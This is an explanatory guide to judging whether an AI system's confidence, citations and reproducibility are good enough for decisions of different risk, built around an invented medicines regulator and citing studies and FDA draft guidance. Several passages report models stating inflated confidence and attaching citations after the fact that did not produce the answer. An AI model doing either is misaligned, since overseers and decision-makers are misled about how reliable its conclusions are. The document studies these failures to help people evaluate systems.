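# Judging whether an AI system's conclusions are calibrated and reproducible enough for the risk of a decision

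## What is being judged and the terms it needs

AI systems built on large language models can read a body of evidence, such as a set of clinical papers or accident reports, and answer a question about it. The answer often comes with a confidence percentage and citations to the source documents. Someone then has to decide whether to act on the answer, check it first or set it aside. Evaluating a system for this use means testing how reliable its confidence, citations and reasoning are on cases with known answers, and weighing the results against how serious a mistake would be.

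In an invented example, a medicines regulator collects safety reports, which doctors, patients and manufacturers send in when someone falls ill after taking a medicine. The regulator's AI system reads all the reports on one medicine to determine whether the medicine causes liver injury. It returns a yes, with 95% confidence and six citations. The question is whether that conclusion is good enough to act on.

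Nobody can tell from the output alone. The system may be right 95 times in 100 when it reports 95%, or it may attach 95% to every answer. The citations may lead to reports about some other medicine. Six reports may support the answer while sixty in the same file count against it, and a second run on the same file might return a no. The setting is close to real practice. A working group of the Council for International Organizations of Medical Sciences (CIOMS, 2025) recorded in its minutes that AI was moving from concept to practice in processing safety reports and detecting new risks.

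Here, a *conclusion* is the answer an AI system gives to a defined question after working through evidence. Its *stated confidence* is the probability the system assigns to that answer being right.

### Four properties that can come apart

*Calibration* is the agreement between stated confidence and the share of conclusions that prove right at that confidence. For example, about 80% of the conclusions stated with 80% confidence should be right. Checking this requires many conclusions and an *answer key*, a set of verified correct answers to score them against. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models reported 88% confidence on average and were right 79% of the time.

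Calibration is a weaker requirement than it seems. A program that picks yes or no by coin flip and reports 50% confidence each time is perfectly calibrated, because it is right half the time whatever the truth is. But it uses no evidence, any citations it adds have no bearing on its answer, and a second run reverses the answer half the time.

*Citation correctness* concerns the sources in the list. A *supported citation* has a source that exists and backs the claim attached to it. The first condition is much easier to meet than the second. In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) had fourteen models write research reports, then fetched the pages the reports cited. For the models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of the links worked, but only 39 to 77% of the citations backed the specific facts attached to them. At those rates, between two and five of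 the regulator's six citations would be supported.

Even a supported citation can mislead about where an answer came from. Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024), in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, give the example of a question about Germany's capital. A model that learned "Berlin" in training can write the answer first and then attach a document that agrees. The document supports the claim, but the answer would have been the same without it. A *used citation* leads to a source that the answer depended on. Up to 57% of citations in Wallat and colleagues' experiment failed this test, while Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, found that roughly one in seven failed on questions based on Wikipedia, so the rate seems to vary a good deal with the model and the test. This matters to the regulator because, if the model picked up the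 medicine's bad reputation in training, the six reports may have added nothing to its answer.

A system can support every citation and still be neither calibrated nor reproducible. For example, it might pick six reports at random from a long file and describe each one accurately, with the right reference. If those six happen to implicate the medicine, it answers yes with 99% confidence. On the next run, it may pick six that suggest the opposite and answer no with 99% confidence.

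Above all, that system lacks *grounding*, because its conclusion does not follow from the evidence as a whole, including the reports that the answer leaves out. *Confident but unsupported* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studied grounding on a question very close to the regulator's. The researchers asked five models to rate the risk of liver injury for 47 drugs. For 38 of these, their search of PubMed, an index of medical papers, had found no direct evidence. Without documents, the models declined to rate those 38 drugs only 5 to 33% of the time. An answer can still be right when it rests on nothing a reviewer could inspect, and many of these ratings may have been sensible. Two experts reviewed 24 low-risk ratings that models had produced without documents. One found all 24 clinically reasonable, and the other found 22 reasonable.

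Sound reasoning can also lead to a false conclusion. A later audit showed that the researchers' search had caught only nine of the fourteen drugs with direct evidence in PubMed titles and abstracts. For the other five, a model that reported "no direct evidence" would have reasoned soundly from the documents it had, but its statement about the literature would have been false. A system may also weigh a file properly but number its references wrongly and give 99% confidence to a conclusion that the evidence makes only likely. If the file supports two defensible readings, the next run may choose the other.

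*Reproducibility* means that repeating the work with the same question and evidence leads to the same conclusion. *Run-to-run disagreement*, the chance that two runs on the same case give different conclusions, measures how far a system falls short of this. Agreement between runs is not a sign of truth, though people easily mistake it for one. A program that prints "yes, 99%" and the same six made-up references for every medicine is perfectly reproducible but otherwise useless.

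Real models behave this way on some questions. *Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) describes "self-consistent errors", wrong answers that a model repeats with the same meaning in all fifteen further samples. A standard method that detects errors by looking for disagreement among samples did about as well as guessing on these, and sometimes worse. The models in that study were fairly small, but newer reasoning models may be more prone to the problem. In *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, Althoubi (2026) tested the same models with reasoning mode on and off. In all ten comparisons, two wrong answers were more likely to match with reasoning on.

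In *Large Language Models for World Health Organization–Uppsala Monitoring Centre Drug–Adverse Event Causality*, Ha, Kim and colleagues (2026) had four models judge whether a drug had caused an adverse event. Each model judged 337 pairs of drug and event five times, using reports to the US Food and Drug Administration. With its best prompt, GPT-5.4 scored 0.884 for agreement between its own runs, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. It matched the experts' classification 69% of the time.

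### Accuracy, calibration and discrimination

*Accuracy* is the share of conclusions that are right, regardless of their stated confidence. *Discrimination* is how well stated confidence separates right conclusions from wrong ones. A common measure of discrimination is the probability that a randomly chosen right conclusion has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score of 50% is no better than chance, and 100% is perfect.

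Both are easy to confuse with calibration. Suppose three systems each judge 100 medicines and each is right on 70 of them.

| System | Stated confidence | Right conclusions | Calibrated? | Separates right from wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | 70% on all 100 | 70 of 100 | Yes | Not at all |
| Two-level | 90% on 50, 50% on the other 50 | 45 of 50, 25 of 50 | Yes | Partly |
| Inflated | 99% on 70, 95% on the other 30 | 70 of 70, 0 of 30 | No | Perfectly |

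The flat system is calibrated but useless for sorting cases. A regulator who acts on every conclusion at 70% acts on 30 wrong ones out of 100, and one who requires more than 70% never acts. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) make the same point in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, using a constant confidence of 60%. *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026) describes a model that reports 30% on every item and is right on 30% of them, so its calibration error is close to zero even though it is wrong most of the time.

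The two-level system has the same accuracy and is also perfectly calibrated, and a regulator who acts only on its 90% conclusions makes five errors in fifty. In the inflated system, every conclusion given 95% is wrong. Someone with an answer key could discover this, draw the line at 97% and make no mistakes on these hundred medicines, but someone who took the percentages at face value would act on all of them and be wrong thirty times.

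Language models usually discriminate only partially between right and wrong answers to factual questions, as the two-level system does, so withholding their least confident answers also removes many correct ones. Yona, Geva and Matias simulated a well-calibrated model that was wrong on 25% of questions and discriminated about as well as published methods do. Lowering its error rate to 5% this way required withholding 52% of its correct answers. Better calibration does not guarantee better discrimination. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, tested fifteen models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 and found that the recent ones were noticeably better calibrated. Discrimination had generally improved on simulated customer service, but not on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, where it was worse in some of the newest models.

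Accuracy, calibration and discrimination don't show whether a system makes the same errors in every run. The flat system might be right on the same 70 medicines each time. Or it might have an independent 70% chance of being right on each medicine in each run, in which case two runs would disagree on 42% of the medicines (0.7 × 0.3, doubled because either run may be the wrong one). All three measures would be the same in both cases, apart from chance variation.

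All three are also properties of a collection of conclusions. A single conclusion is right or wrong, and high confidence does not guarantee that it is right. The audit *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that a model called Jev made 6 errors among the 819 answers in Portuguese to which it gave a confidence of 0.97 or more. That error rate is below 1%, better than the 3% that a confidence of 0.97 allows, but a user could not identify the six wrong answers from the confidence alone.

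### A threshold for one conclusion, a limit for the system

The *confidence threshold* is the confidence that a single conclusion must reach before anyone acts on it. If the threshold for a decision were 90%, the regulator's 95% would pass. A conclusion at 85% would go to a person or to further checks, which is called *deferral*.

An *acceptance limit* applies to the whole system. It is the worst measured value at which the regulator may still use the system for a given decision. For example, the limit might be that two runs disagree on no more than 5% of cases. It has to be set before testing because anyone who has seen the results can choose a limit that the system meets. Rabanser and colleagues similarly suggest that an organisation could require minimum scores for consistency and safety before it moves an AI agent from a trial into production, much as aircraft must pass certification.

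A conclusion can clear its threshold even when the system fails its limit. Suppose that, in testing, conclusions given at 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time. The regulator's yes, given at 95%, still clears a threshold of 90%, but the 95% overstates how likely it is to be right. Even a system that meets every limit will produce many conclusions that fall below the threshold, and deferring those is part of using it properly.

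### Three decisions on the same conclusion

How high to set each cut-off depends on what the regulator plans to do with the answer. The *error penalty*, λ (lambda), is the loss from acting on a wrong conclusion divided by the gain from acting on a right one. A short formula converts λ into the confidence threshold. The regulator in the example faces three decisions. Their λ values, like the rest of the example, are invented, and they keep the arithmetic easy.

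| Decision | What the regulator does on a yes | λ |
|---|---|---|
| A | Puts this file first in a reviewer's reading order | 1 |
| B | Opens a formal investigation | 9 |
| C | Suspends sales with no further check | 99 |

In decision A, a wrong yes wastes about as much of a reviewer's time as a right yes saves. In decision B, one needless investigation does as much harm as nine warranted ones do good, because it ties up staff and casts doubt on a medicine that caused no harm. In decision C, patients lose a treatment that may be working for them before anyone looks at the evidence. λ is a ratio, so it does not by itself measure the size of the harm. A real regulator might well argue for a λ below 99 in decision C, because a justified suspension also has a large benefit in sparing people liver failure.

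The same yes, with 95% confidence and the same six citations, could be more than enough for decision A and far too little for decision C. Ha and colleagues took a similar view of the models they tested, which they considered suitable for preliminary sorting of cases but not for independent decisions.

All three decisions follow a yes from the system. Closing a file because the system returned a no would be a separate decision with its own λ. That λ may be high, because without documents, every model that Shi and colleagues tested confidently rated some drugs low-risk even though reference lists link them to liver injury.

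## Rating the risk of the decision

How much evidence a decision needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do and how far the AI system's answer determines the decision. An organisation should rate both, and set its acceptance limits, before it tests the system.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which approves medicines and monitors their safety, proposed a way of doing this in January 2025. The FDA's *Considerations for the Use of Artificial Intelligence to Support Regulatory Decision-Making* (2025) gives advice to companies that use AI to produce evidence about a drug's safety, effectiveness or quality. One of the uses it lists is evaluating reports of side effects from drugs already on sale, which is close to what the invented regulator's system does. The method has seven steps:

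1. Define the question that the model will help to answer.
2. Define the *context of use*: what the model will do, and what other evidence will bear on the question.
3. Assess the model risk.
4. Plan how to establish that the model's output is credible in that role.
5. Carry out the plan.
6. Document the results and any departures from the plan.
7. Decide whether the model is adequate for the role.

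The first three steps make up the rating. The other four correspond to the testing and the verdict.

The advice still seems to be a draft in late 2026, and even a final version would not be binding. The FDA's page for the document carries the label "Not for implementation". Bilodeau (2026), in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*, reported that the agency's commissioner and chief AI officer had both left, and that the pace of its AI plans had become uncertain. The method is still useful to organisations the advice does not cover, such as the invented regulator.

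### Model influence and decision consequence

The FDA breaks model risk into two parts. *Model influence* is how much the AI model's output contributes to answering the question, compared with the other evidence. *Decision consequence* is how serious the outcome would be if the decision were wrong. Both depend on how the model is used, so the same model can be low-risk in one role and high-risk in another.

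The FDA gives two invented examples. In one, a drug under development can cause a life-threatening reaction, and an AI model predicts which trial participants are at low risk of it. Those participants go home after their dose, while the others stay in hospital for 24 hours. The model alone determines who goes home, so its influence is high. A participant wrongly classified as low risk could have the reaction far from treatment, so the consequence of an error is also high. The FDA therefore rates the model risk as high.

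In the other example, an AI system inspects images of vials to check that each contains the right volume of an injectable drug. A wrong volume could lead to medication errors, so the consequence is again high. But the manufacturer also measures the volume directly in a sample of vials from every batch before release. The FDA therefore rates the model's influence as low and the overall risk as medium.

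An extra check, such as measuring a sample, can reduce the model's influence on the decision but not the consequence rating. The FDA wants companies to rate the consequence of a wrong decision without regard to how they use the model, which stops them from counting the same safeguard twice.

The FDA adapted these ideas from ASME V&V 40, a standard from the American Society of Mechanical Engineers for judging physics-based computer models of medical devices, such as a simulation of the stress on an implant. Engineers can check such a simulation against known equations as well as experiments. No comparable equations exist for whether a medicine causes liver injury, so testing a language model on that question depends much more on cases with known answers. The FDA kept the parts about defining the question, the context of use and the risk, which carry over fairly easily because they concern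 the decision more than the technology.

### Severity, reversibility and detection

To judge how serious a wrong decision would be, the FDA recommends considering how severe the resulting harm could be and how probable it is. It adds that some risk-management methods also consider how easy the harm would be to detect. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for evaluating AI systems in use, also records how many people the harm reaches, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. It rates any irreversible harm as high-consequence, even if its severity is otherwise modest, and however good the safeguards are.

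Reversibility and detection matter because they determine whether a mistake gets corrected. If a wrong answer delays a file by a day, the reviewer who opens it will soon notice. But if a wrong answer removes a medicine from the market, the mistake may never be discovered, because patients stop taking the medicine and there are no new reports that could contradict the answer.

How serious an error would be is also separate from how well the evidence supports the answer. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) argue in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that an institution must assess both, since even a well-supported conclusion can have terrible consequences if it is wrong, and a baseless one may do no harm.

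### The expected loss

A short formula shows how these pieces fit together. For a given system and one kind of harm, Srivastava writes the expected loss as

*E*[loss] = *P*(failure) × *P*(harm | failure) × *E*[severity | failure and harm]

The vertical bar means "given". The first factor is the chance that the system fails in any one case, the second is the chance that a failure leads to harm despite the safeguards, and the third is the average size of the harm when that happens. The formula follows from the rules of probability, so it holds whenever the three factors refer to the same events, and the only uncertainty is in the numbers put into it.

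Suppose that the regulator's system returns a wrong yes on 5% of files, and that 2,000 patients take a typical medicine. In decision C, a yes suspends sales with no further check, so every wrong yes causes patients to lose a medicine they should have kept. The expected loss is 0.05 × 1 × 2,000, or 100 patients per file. In decision B, a yes only opens an investigation. If investigators recommend a wrongful suspension after one wrong yes in 50, the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.02 × 2,000, or 2 patients per file. The investigation makes the expected loss fifty times smaller, even though the AI system's error rate is the same.

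The second factor is easy to get wrong because it depends on how well investigators do on files that misled the AI system. They may do well on ordinary files but worse on these, which are probably harder than average and may mislead people in the same way.

The average also doesn't show how the harm is distributed. Here, an expected loss of 100 patients per file means that 95% of files lead to no wrongful suspension, while in the other 5%, 2,000 people lose a medicine at once. Srivastava therefore treats the loss in bad cases separately from the average. He also restricts the formula to harms that can be measured on a proper scale, such as money, hours or people affected, so damage to the regulator's reputation needs a separate judgement.

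Even a correct decision can cause harm. If the medicine does injure some patients' livers, suspending it still takes it away from others who were doing well on it. Srivastava's formula excludes such harms, and the regulator has to weigh them separately when deciding whether a yes should lead to suspension.

Nobody knows the first factor until the tests have measured it, so the rating has to rest on the other two. Model influence affects how often a wrong conclusion leads to a wrong decision, and decision consequence covers the results of that decision.

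### Rating decisions A, B and C

The FDA's draft includes a grid in which risk rises with either the model's influence or the consequence of the decision, but it leaves the ratings to expert judgement. The regulator needs a rule for combining influence and consequence. Suppose it sets the risk at the level of the decision's consequence and lowers it by one level if the model's influence is low. This rule matches the FDA's risk ratings in both of the draft's examples, though another organisation might reasonably choose a stricter one.

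The three decisions involve different questions, but in each context of use, a yes from the AI system triggers the action by itself. The system's influence is therefore high in all three, and the differences in risk come from the consequences.

| Decision | Harm from a wrong yes | Can it be undone? | Would anyone notice? | Consequence | Model risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: read first | Another file waits a little longer | Yes, almost at once | Yes, when the reviewer reads the file | Low | Low |
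| B: investigate | Lost staff time and doubt about a safe medicine | Partly, since the doubt may persist | Probably, during the investigation | Medium | Medium |
| C: suspend | Patients lose a treatment that works | Not for those who get worse | Perhaps never | High | High |

The low rating for decision A depends on reviewers reading every file. If they read the first twenty each month and never read the rest, the order determines which medicines anyone examines, and a wrong yes can push a dangerous medicine out of the twenty. That would be a different decision, with much more serious consequences.

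The rating for decision C depends on the medicine. Suspending one of ten similar painkillers would inconvenience patients, while suspending the only drug that controls someone's epilepsy could kill them. A regulator might rate the painkiller suspension as medium risk, but it would have to do so before seeing what the system concluded about the drug.

The error penalty λ is a ratio, so it does not determine the rating by itself. Two decisions can have the same λ even though one risks an hour of someone's time and the other risks lives. The rating also accounts for the absolute size of the harm, which affects how much testing is worthwhile.

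### Risk levels with and without numbers

In some industries, a risk level comes with a maximum failure rate. IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems such as emergency shutdowns in chemical plants, defines four *safety integrity levels*. If a system is rarely needed, level 1 allows it to fail between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10 of those times. Each higher level divides those rates by ten, so level 4 allows between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000. In aviation, regulators expect a failure that would destroy a large aircraft to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. For a failure that would cause a large loss of safety margins and perhaps a few deaths, the limit is about once in ten million.

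These numbers make it hard to relax the standard after a disappointing test. They work best for physical parts, whose failure rates engineers can estimate from long experience. Software does not wear out, and a mistake in the code causes the same failure whenever the same conditions arise. The usual standards in both fields therefore prescribe how carefully developers must write and check the software at each level, rather than setting a failure rate for software mistakes.

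A language model is software too, but an evaluator can measure how often it is wrong on a defined type of case, so a numerical limit is possible if a test can confirm it. With a few hundred solved cases, the regulator might be able to show that the error rate is below 1 in 50. It could not show that the rate is below 1 in 100,000, so it would gain nothing by copying level 4 for decision C.

Most rules for AI require more evidence when the risk is greater but give no number. The FDA recommends stricter performance criteria for high-risk models without setting any. The EU's AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, a legal category covering uses such as recruitment and law enforcement, to be appropriately accurate. As *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) describes, the provider, usually the company that develops the system, must test it against measures and probability thresholds that the provider chooses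 in advance, and must state the system's accuracy in the instructions for use. For many high-risk uses, the provider also assesses compliance itself.

Yorke analysed 37 UK and EU documents on AI in public services that were current in October 2026. Both sets covered testing and oversight but left important choices about measures and thresholds to providers and public bodies. The AI Act requires consistent performance but doesn't specify a statistic for agreement between repeated runs. A UK testing framework gives an example threshold in which reviewers should find more than 80% of sampled outputs acceptable. This would allow almost one output in five to be unacceptable, which might be fine for decision A but not for decision C.

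There is good reason not to set a single limit in law, because the right limit for sorting files would be reckless for suspending sales, and the people who run a service know its risks best. But organisations that can choose their own measure can choose a flattering one. Yorke had eight setups of the model GPT-4o sort questions to the UK prime minister into 21 topics. The default setup agreed with human coders on 69.6% of questions. Keeping only the questions on which all eight setups agreed raised that figure to 79.0%, although no answer had changed. An organisation that chose its measure after seeing these results could truthfully report the higher figure.

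Some regulators have responded to language models by excluding them from critical tasks. In July 2025 the European Commission published a draft of Annex 22, a new part of the EU's manufacturing rules for medicines. For critical tasks, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity, the draft permits only models that always give the same output for the same input and do not keep learning during use. It advises against using language models for these tasks. Under such a rule, the system could not be used for decision C, however well it performed in tests.

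US banking regulators also left these models out of their guidance, but did not advise against using them. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued in April with two other agencies, replaced 2011 guidance on how banks should check the models they rely on. One of those agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), said the new guidance doesn't cover generative AI, which includes language models, or AI agents because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The law firm Davis Polk noted that the agencies had promised to ask for public comment on banks' use of AI. That request was still only planned in July, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026). A bank that uses a language model to assess loans therefore has little specific guidance on how to rate the risk, and has to work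 it out much as the invented regulator does.

### Whether human review lowers the risk

An organisation whose decision is rated high-risk will often propose adding a human reviewer. *AI and Human Oversight* (Kandikatla and Radeljić, 2025) matches the type of human involvement to the level of risk. People monitor low-risk systems and step in when something looks wrong. At higher risk levels, they take part in individual decisions. This is sensible if reviewers catch mistakes, but the paper also quotes the researcher Ben Green's objection that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions".

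In the vial example, the measured sample lowers the model's influence because the measurements would be the same whatever the AI system reported. A reviewer who reads the system's answer before deciding whether to approve it is not independent in that way, because the answer may affect what they look for and how hard they look.

Wrong advice from an AI system can make experts much less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to assess 50 breast X-rays. Each X-ray came with a suggested category that the radiologists believed was from an AI system, but the suggestion was deliberately wrong for 12 of the X-rays. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. The most experienced group was less affected, but its accuracy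 still fell from 82% to 46%.

Doctors trained in the use of AI still seem to be misled by its errors. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025), in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, gave six written cases to 44 doctors who had completed a course on AI. All of the doctors could consult advice from a language model, but for half of them the researchers had put errors into the advice on three cases. That group scored 73% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the doctors who had error-free advice.

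Both experiments used far more errors than a reviewer would meet in practice with a good AI system. It is unclear whether reviewers in practice would do better or worse than the participants. Frequent errors might make people more suspicious, in which case reviewers who see one wrong answer a month would do even worse. But a drug-safety assessor with a week to examine a file has more time to find a mistake than a doctor working through a set of test cases.

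The regulator can find out whether its reviewers catch the system's mistakes only by testing them. It could take files whose correct answer is known to be no, attach a wrong yes with a convincing explanation and six citations, and mix them into the reviewers' normal work at the normal pace. The planted errors should resemble the system's real mistakes, because crude ones would be too easy to spot. The regulator would count how many planted errors the reviewers caught and how many correct answers they overturned. The FDA similarly recommends testing the person and the AI system as a team when a person is part of the process, and Srivastava credits a safeguard only if it has worked under realistic failures.

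Suppose the regulator adds a reviewer to decision C, and reviewers catch 30 out of 40 planted errors in a test. One wrong yes in four still leads to a suspension, so the expected loss falls from 100 patients per file to 25, which is still far above the 2 patients per file in decision B. Without such a test, the regulator has no basis for moving decision C from high to medium.

Many organisations plan to have people check only the answers to which the AI system gives low confidence scores, so reviewers won't see errors with high scores. Yorke simulated this with the eight GPT-4o setups by flagging every answer with a score below 0.99. This flagged about 11 of 1,200 answers (0.9%) in one setup and about 490 (41.0%) in another. In the setup with the fewest flagged answers, the rule made almost no difference, as 68.7% of unflagged answers were right, compared with 68.5% of all answers. It worked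 much better in the default setup, where 83.6% of unflagged answers were right, compared with 69.6% of all answers. Part of this difference between setups may come from how Yorke extracted the scores, because in some setups the score could refer to a point in the text before the final answer. Nobody reviewed the flagged answers, so the experiment doesn't show how many errors reviewers would have caught.

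For decision C, it would be more reliable to have an assessor read the file and record a conclusion before seeing the system's answer. That conclusion would count as separate evidence, as the measured vials do, though the same misleading reports could still lead both the assessor and the system to a wrong conclusion. This would take about as much work as assessing the file without AI, but the regulator might well consider that worthwhile for the few files that could lead to a suspension.

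## How confident the system must be before anyone acts

Once the regulator has rated a decision, it can work out the confidence threshold from the error penalty, λ.

### Deriving the threshold

Suppose that acting on a right conclusion gains 1, acting on a wrong one loses λ, and deferring gains 0. If a conclusion has probability *p* of being right, the expected gain from acting on it is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × λ = *p*(1 + λ) − λ

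Acting is at least as good as deferring when this is zero or more, which means

*p* ≥ λ / (1 + λ)

The regulator's three decisions then have these thresholds:

| Decision | λ | Confidence threshold | Expected gain from acting at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: read first | 1 | 50% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 1 = 0.90 |
| B: investigate | 9 | 90% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 9 = 0.50 |
| C: suspend | 99 | 99% | 0.95 − 0.05 × 99 = −4.00 |

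The regulator should act on a yes given with 95% confidence in decisions A and B, and defer in decision C. The gains are in different units, so only their signs matter here.

People often find λ hard to judge directly, so it can help to start from a confidence level and work out the λ it implies. A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so acting on it is worthwhile for any λ up to 19. *Answer or Abstain* (2026) uses an equivalent form, with a penalty of 1 for each deferral and 1/(1 − *t*) for each error, where *t* is the threshold. Setting the threshold at 99% therefore means counting one wrongful suspension as being as bad as 100 deferrals, and if that number seems far too high or too low, λ is wrong.

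This assumes the system is calibrated. If conclusions stated with 95% confidence are right only 80% of the time, acting on them in decision B has an expected gain of 0.80 − 0.20 × 9, or −1.

### When deferring has a cost

Deferring a file takes up an assessor's time, and patients may go on taking a harmful medicine in the meantime. *UtilityBench* (Lei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) shows that if a needless deferral causes a loss of *C*, the threshold falls to (λ − *C*)/(1 + λ). In decision B, a loss half as large as the gain from a warranted investigation would lower the threshold from 90% to 85%.

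The same reasoning can also cover closing a file on a no. Let *p* now be the probability that the medicine causes liver injury. A false alarm costs *F*, a missed case costs *M*, deferral costs *d*, and correct decisions cost nothing. The expected cost is (1 − *p*)*F* for investigating, *pM* for closing the file and *d* for deferring. Comparing each of the first two with *d* gives a three-way rule:

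- Investigate if *p* is at least 1 − *d*/*F*.
- Close the file if *p* is at most *d*/*M*.
- Defer if *p* is in between.

For example, suppose that a needless investigation wastes 40 days of staff time, an assessor's review takes 4 days, and the regulator considers a missed case as bad as losing 200 days. The regulator should investigate at a probability of 1 − 4/40, or 90%, or above, and close the file at 4/200, or 2%, or below. At 50%, investigating would waste 20 days on average and closing the file would lose the equivalent of 100, so the 4-day review is the best choice.

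The 90% threshold is the same as before. Compared with deferring, a correct yes saves 4 days and a wrong yes wastes another 36, so λ is 36/4, or 9. For closing a file, λ is 196/4, or 49, so the system must be 98% confident in a no.

The deferral band narrows as reviews take longer. If a review takes 20 days, the cut-offs move to 50% and 10%. The band vanishes when *d* reaches *FM*/(*F* + *M*), about 33 days in this example. Both cut-offs are then about 17%, so the regulator should investigate cases above that point, close those below it and send none to an assessor.

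Assessors' mistakes also add to *d*, the days lost by deferring a file. If they add an average of 6 days per file, *d* rises from 4 to 10 and the cut-offs become 75% and 5%. The less reliable the assessors are, the more often the regulator should act on the system's conclusion without them.

*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) describes a 1970 version of the rule by C. K. Chow, which assigns a loss of 1 to both kinds of error. If deferring has a loss of 0.2, the rule is to act when the probability is above 80%, so 88% and 96% lead to the same decision. The probabilities therefore need to be accurate near the thresholds but can be rough elsewhere. In medicine, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) uses two thresholds to decide whether a doctor should withhold treatment, order a test or treat at once. Its formulas account for the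 test's own risks and errors.

### Whether models apply the threshold themselves

The regulator could put λ in the prompt and let the system decide when to defer. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, January 2026) introduced a test of this called RiskEval. The prompt offered 1 point for a right answer, took away λ points for a wrong one and gave 0 for abstaining. It also asked the model to state its confidence. The researchers varied λ from 0.1 to 100 but never told the models what confidence threshold it implied.

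They tested ten models:

- GPT-5-mini, GPT-5-nano and GPT-4.1-mini from OpenAI
- Gemini 3 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 3n from Google
- Llama 4 Maverick from Meta
- DeepSeek-V3.2, with and without its reasoning mode
- the reasoning version of Qwen3-Next from Alibaba

The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) and Humanity's Last Exam (very hard questions from many fields).

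*Policy consistency* is the share of questions on which a model answers or abstains as the threshold rule requires, given its stated confidence. *Regret* is the expected score the model loses by departing from the rule, also calculated from its stated confidence. If a model answers with 80% confidence when λ is 99, its expected score is 0.80 − 0.20 × 99 = −19, so its regret is 19. Dividing by 1 + λ gives a normalised regret of 0.19, the distance between its confidence and the 99% threshold.

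The models almost never abstained, however high the penalty λ. Policy consistency was high for λ up to 5, where answering was usually the right choice, but on the two harder question sets it fell sharply once λ reached 10. Regret rose with the penalty. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding whether to abstain made almost no difference. Their stated confidence didn't change with the penalty, nor should it have, since the stakes don't affect whether an answer is right.

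The researchers then applied the threshold outside the model, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below it. The table shows results for five of the ten models on Humanity's Last Exam, averaged over penalties of 10 or more. Scores are divided by 1 + λ, so a model that is always wrong scores close to −1 and one that never answers scores 0.

| Model | Average confidence | Policy consistency | Score, model decides | Score, outside threshold | Recovered |
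|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 85% | 62% | −0.775 | −0.462 | 0.313 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | 40% | −0.517 | −0.169 | 0.347 |
| GPT-5-mini | 67% | 26% | −0.537 | −0.087 | 0.450 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | 12% | −0.610 | −0.033 | 0.577 |
| GPT-5-nano | 51% | 19% | −0.688 | −0.004 | 0.685 |

The outside threshold raised all ten models' scores by between 0.313 and 0.685, but every score stayed below zero, which is what a model would get by never answering. With calibrated confidence, the rule would score at least zero on average, so the remaining loss comes mostly from overconfidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest policy consistency of the ten but gained the least. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy was 73 percentage points, so it was often wrong when its stated confidence was high enough to justify answering.

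A model's confidence can also be too low. Averaged over all penalties, GPT-5-nano did slightly worse on the school mathematics questions with the outside threshold (0.425) than without it (0.434), probably because the rule discarded many right answers.

### Results from other models

Larger models seem to respond more to the stakes. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (February 2026), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues put 4,326 short factual questions to Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. All four abstained more often as the threshold rose, but with λ at 3 or 9 they still scored worse than if they had abstained on every question. The study's prompts stated the threshold itself, which may explain part of the difference from RiskEval.

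However, a model can abstain more often without following the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested twelve versions of four small open models. At a threshold of 75%, telling them to reply with only an answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that instruction in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed the rate by less than one percentage point.

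The regulator can check for this by running the same files with several values of λ. A system that follows the rule, and whose confidence doesn't depend on λ, will never defer a file when λ is 1 but act on it when λ is 9. Without the "I abstain" instruction, one of Moon's models made this kind of inconsistent decision on 40% of questions.

Lei and colleagues tested 20 newer models on 15,000 questions, half of which the models should have refused, for example because they rested on a false premise. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 75% of the answerable questions correctly but refused only 62% of those it should have refused. Gemini 3.6 Flash answered 62% correctly and refused 92%. When the researchers weighted errors by their consequences, Gemini 3.6 Flash scored higher. Asking four models to consider the risk of each question before answering had inconsistent effects. None of these studies covers the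 strongest models of late 2026, which may adjust better to a stated penalty.

Training has a larger effect than prompting. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) trained a small model on mathematics problems with the penalty built into its reward. Raising the penalty λ from 0 to 10 cut wrong answers from 11.4% to 2.75%, but increased abstention from almost nothing to 34%. Each version of the model suited only one penalty. A single model trained to read λ from the prompt responded only weakly to it, so the regulator might need a separate model for each decision.

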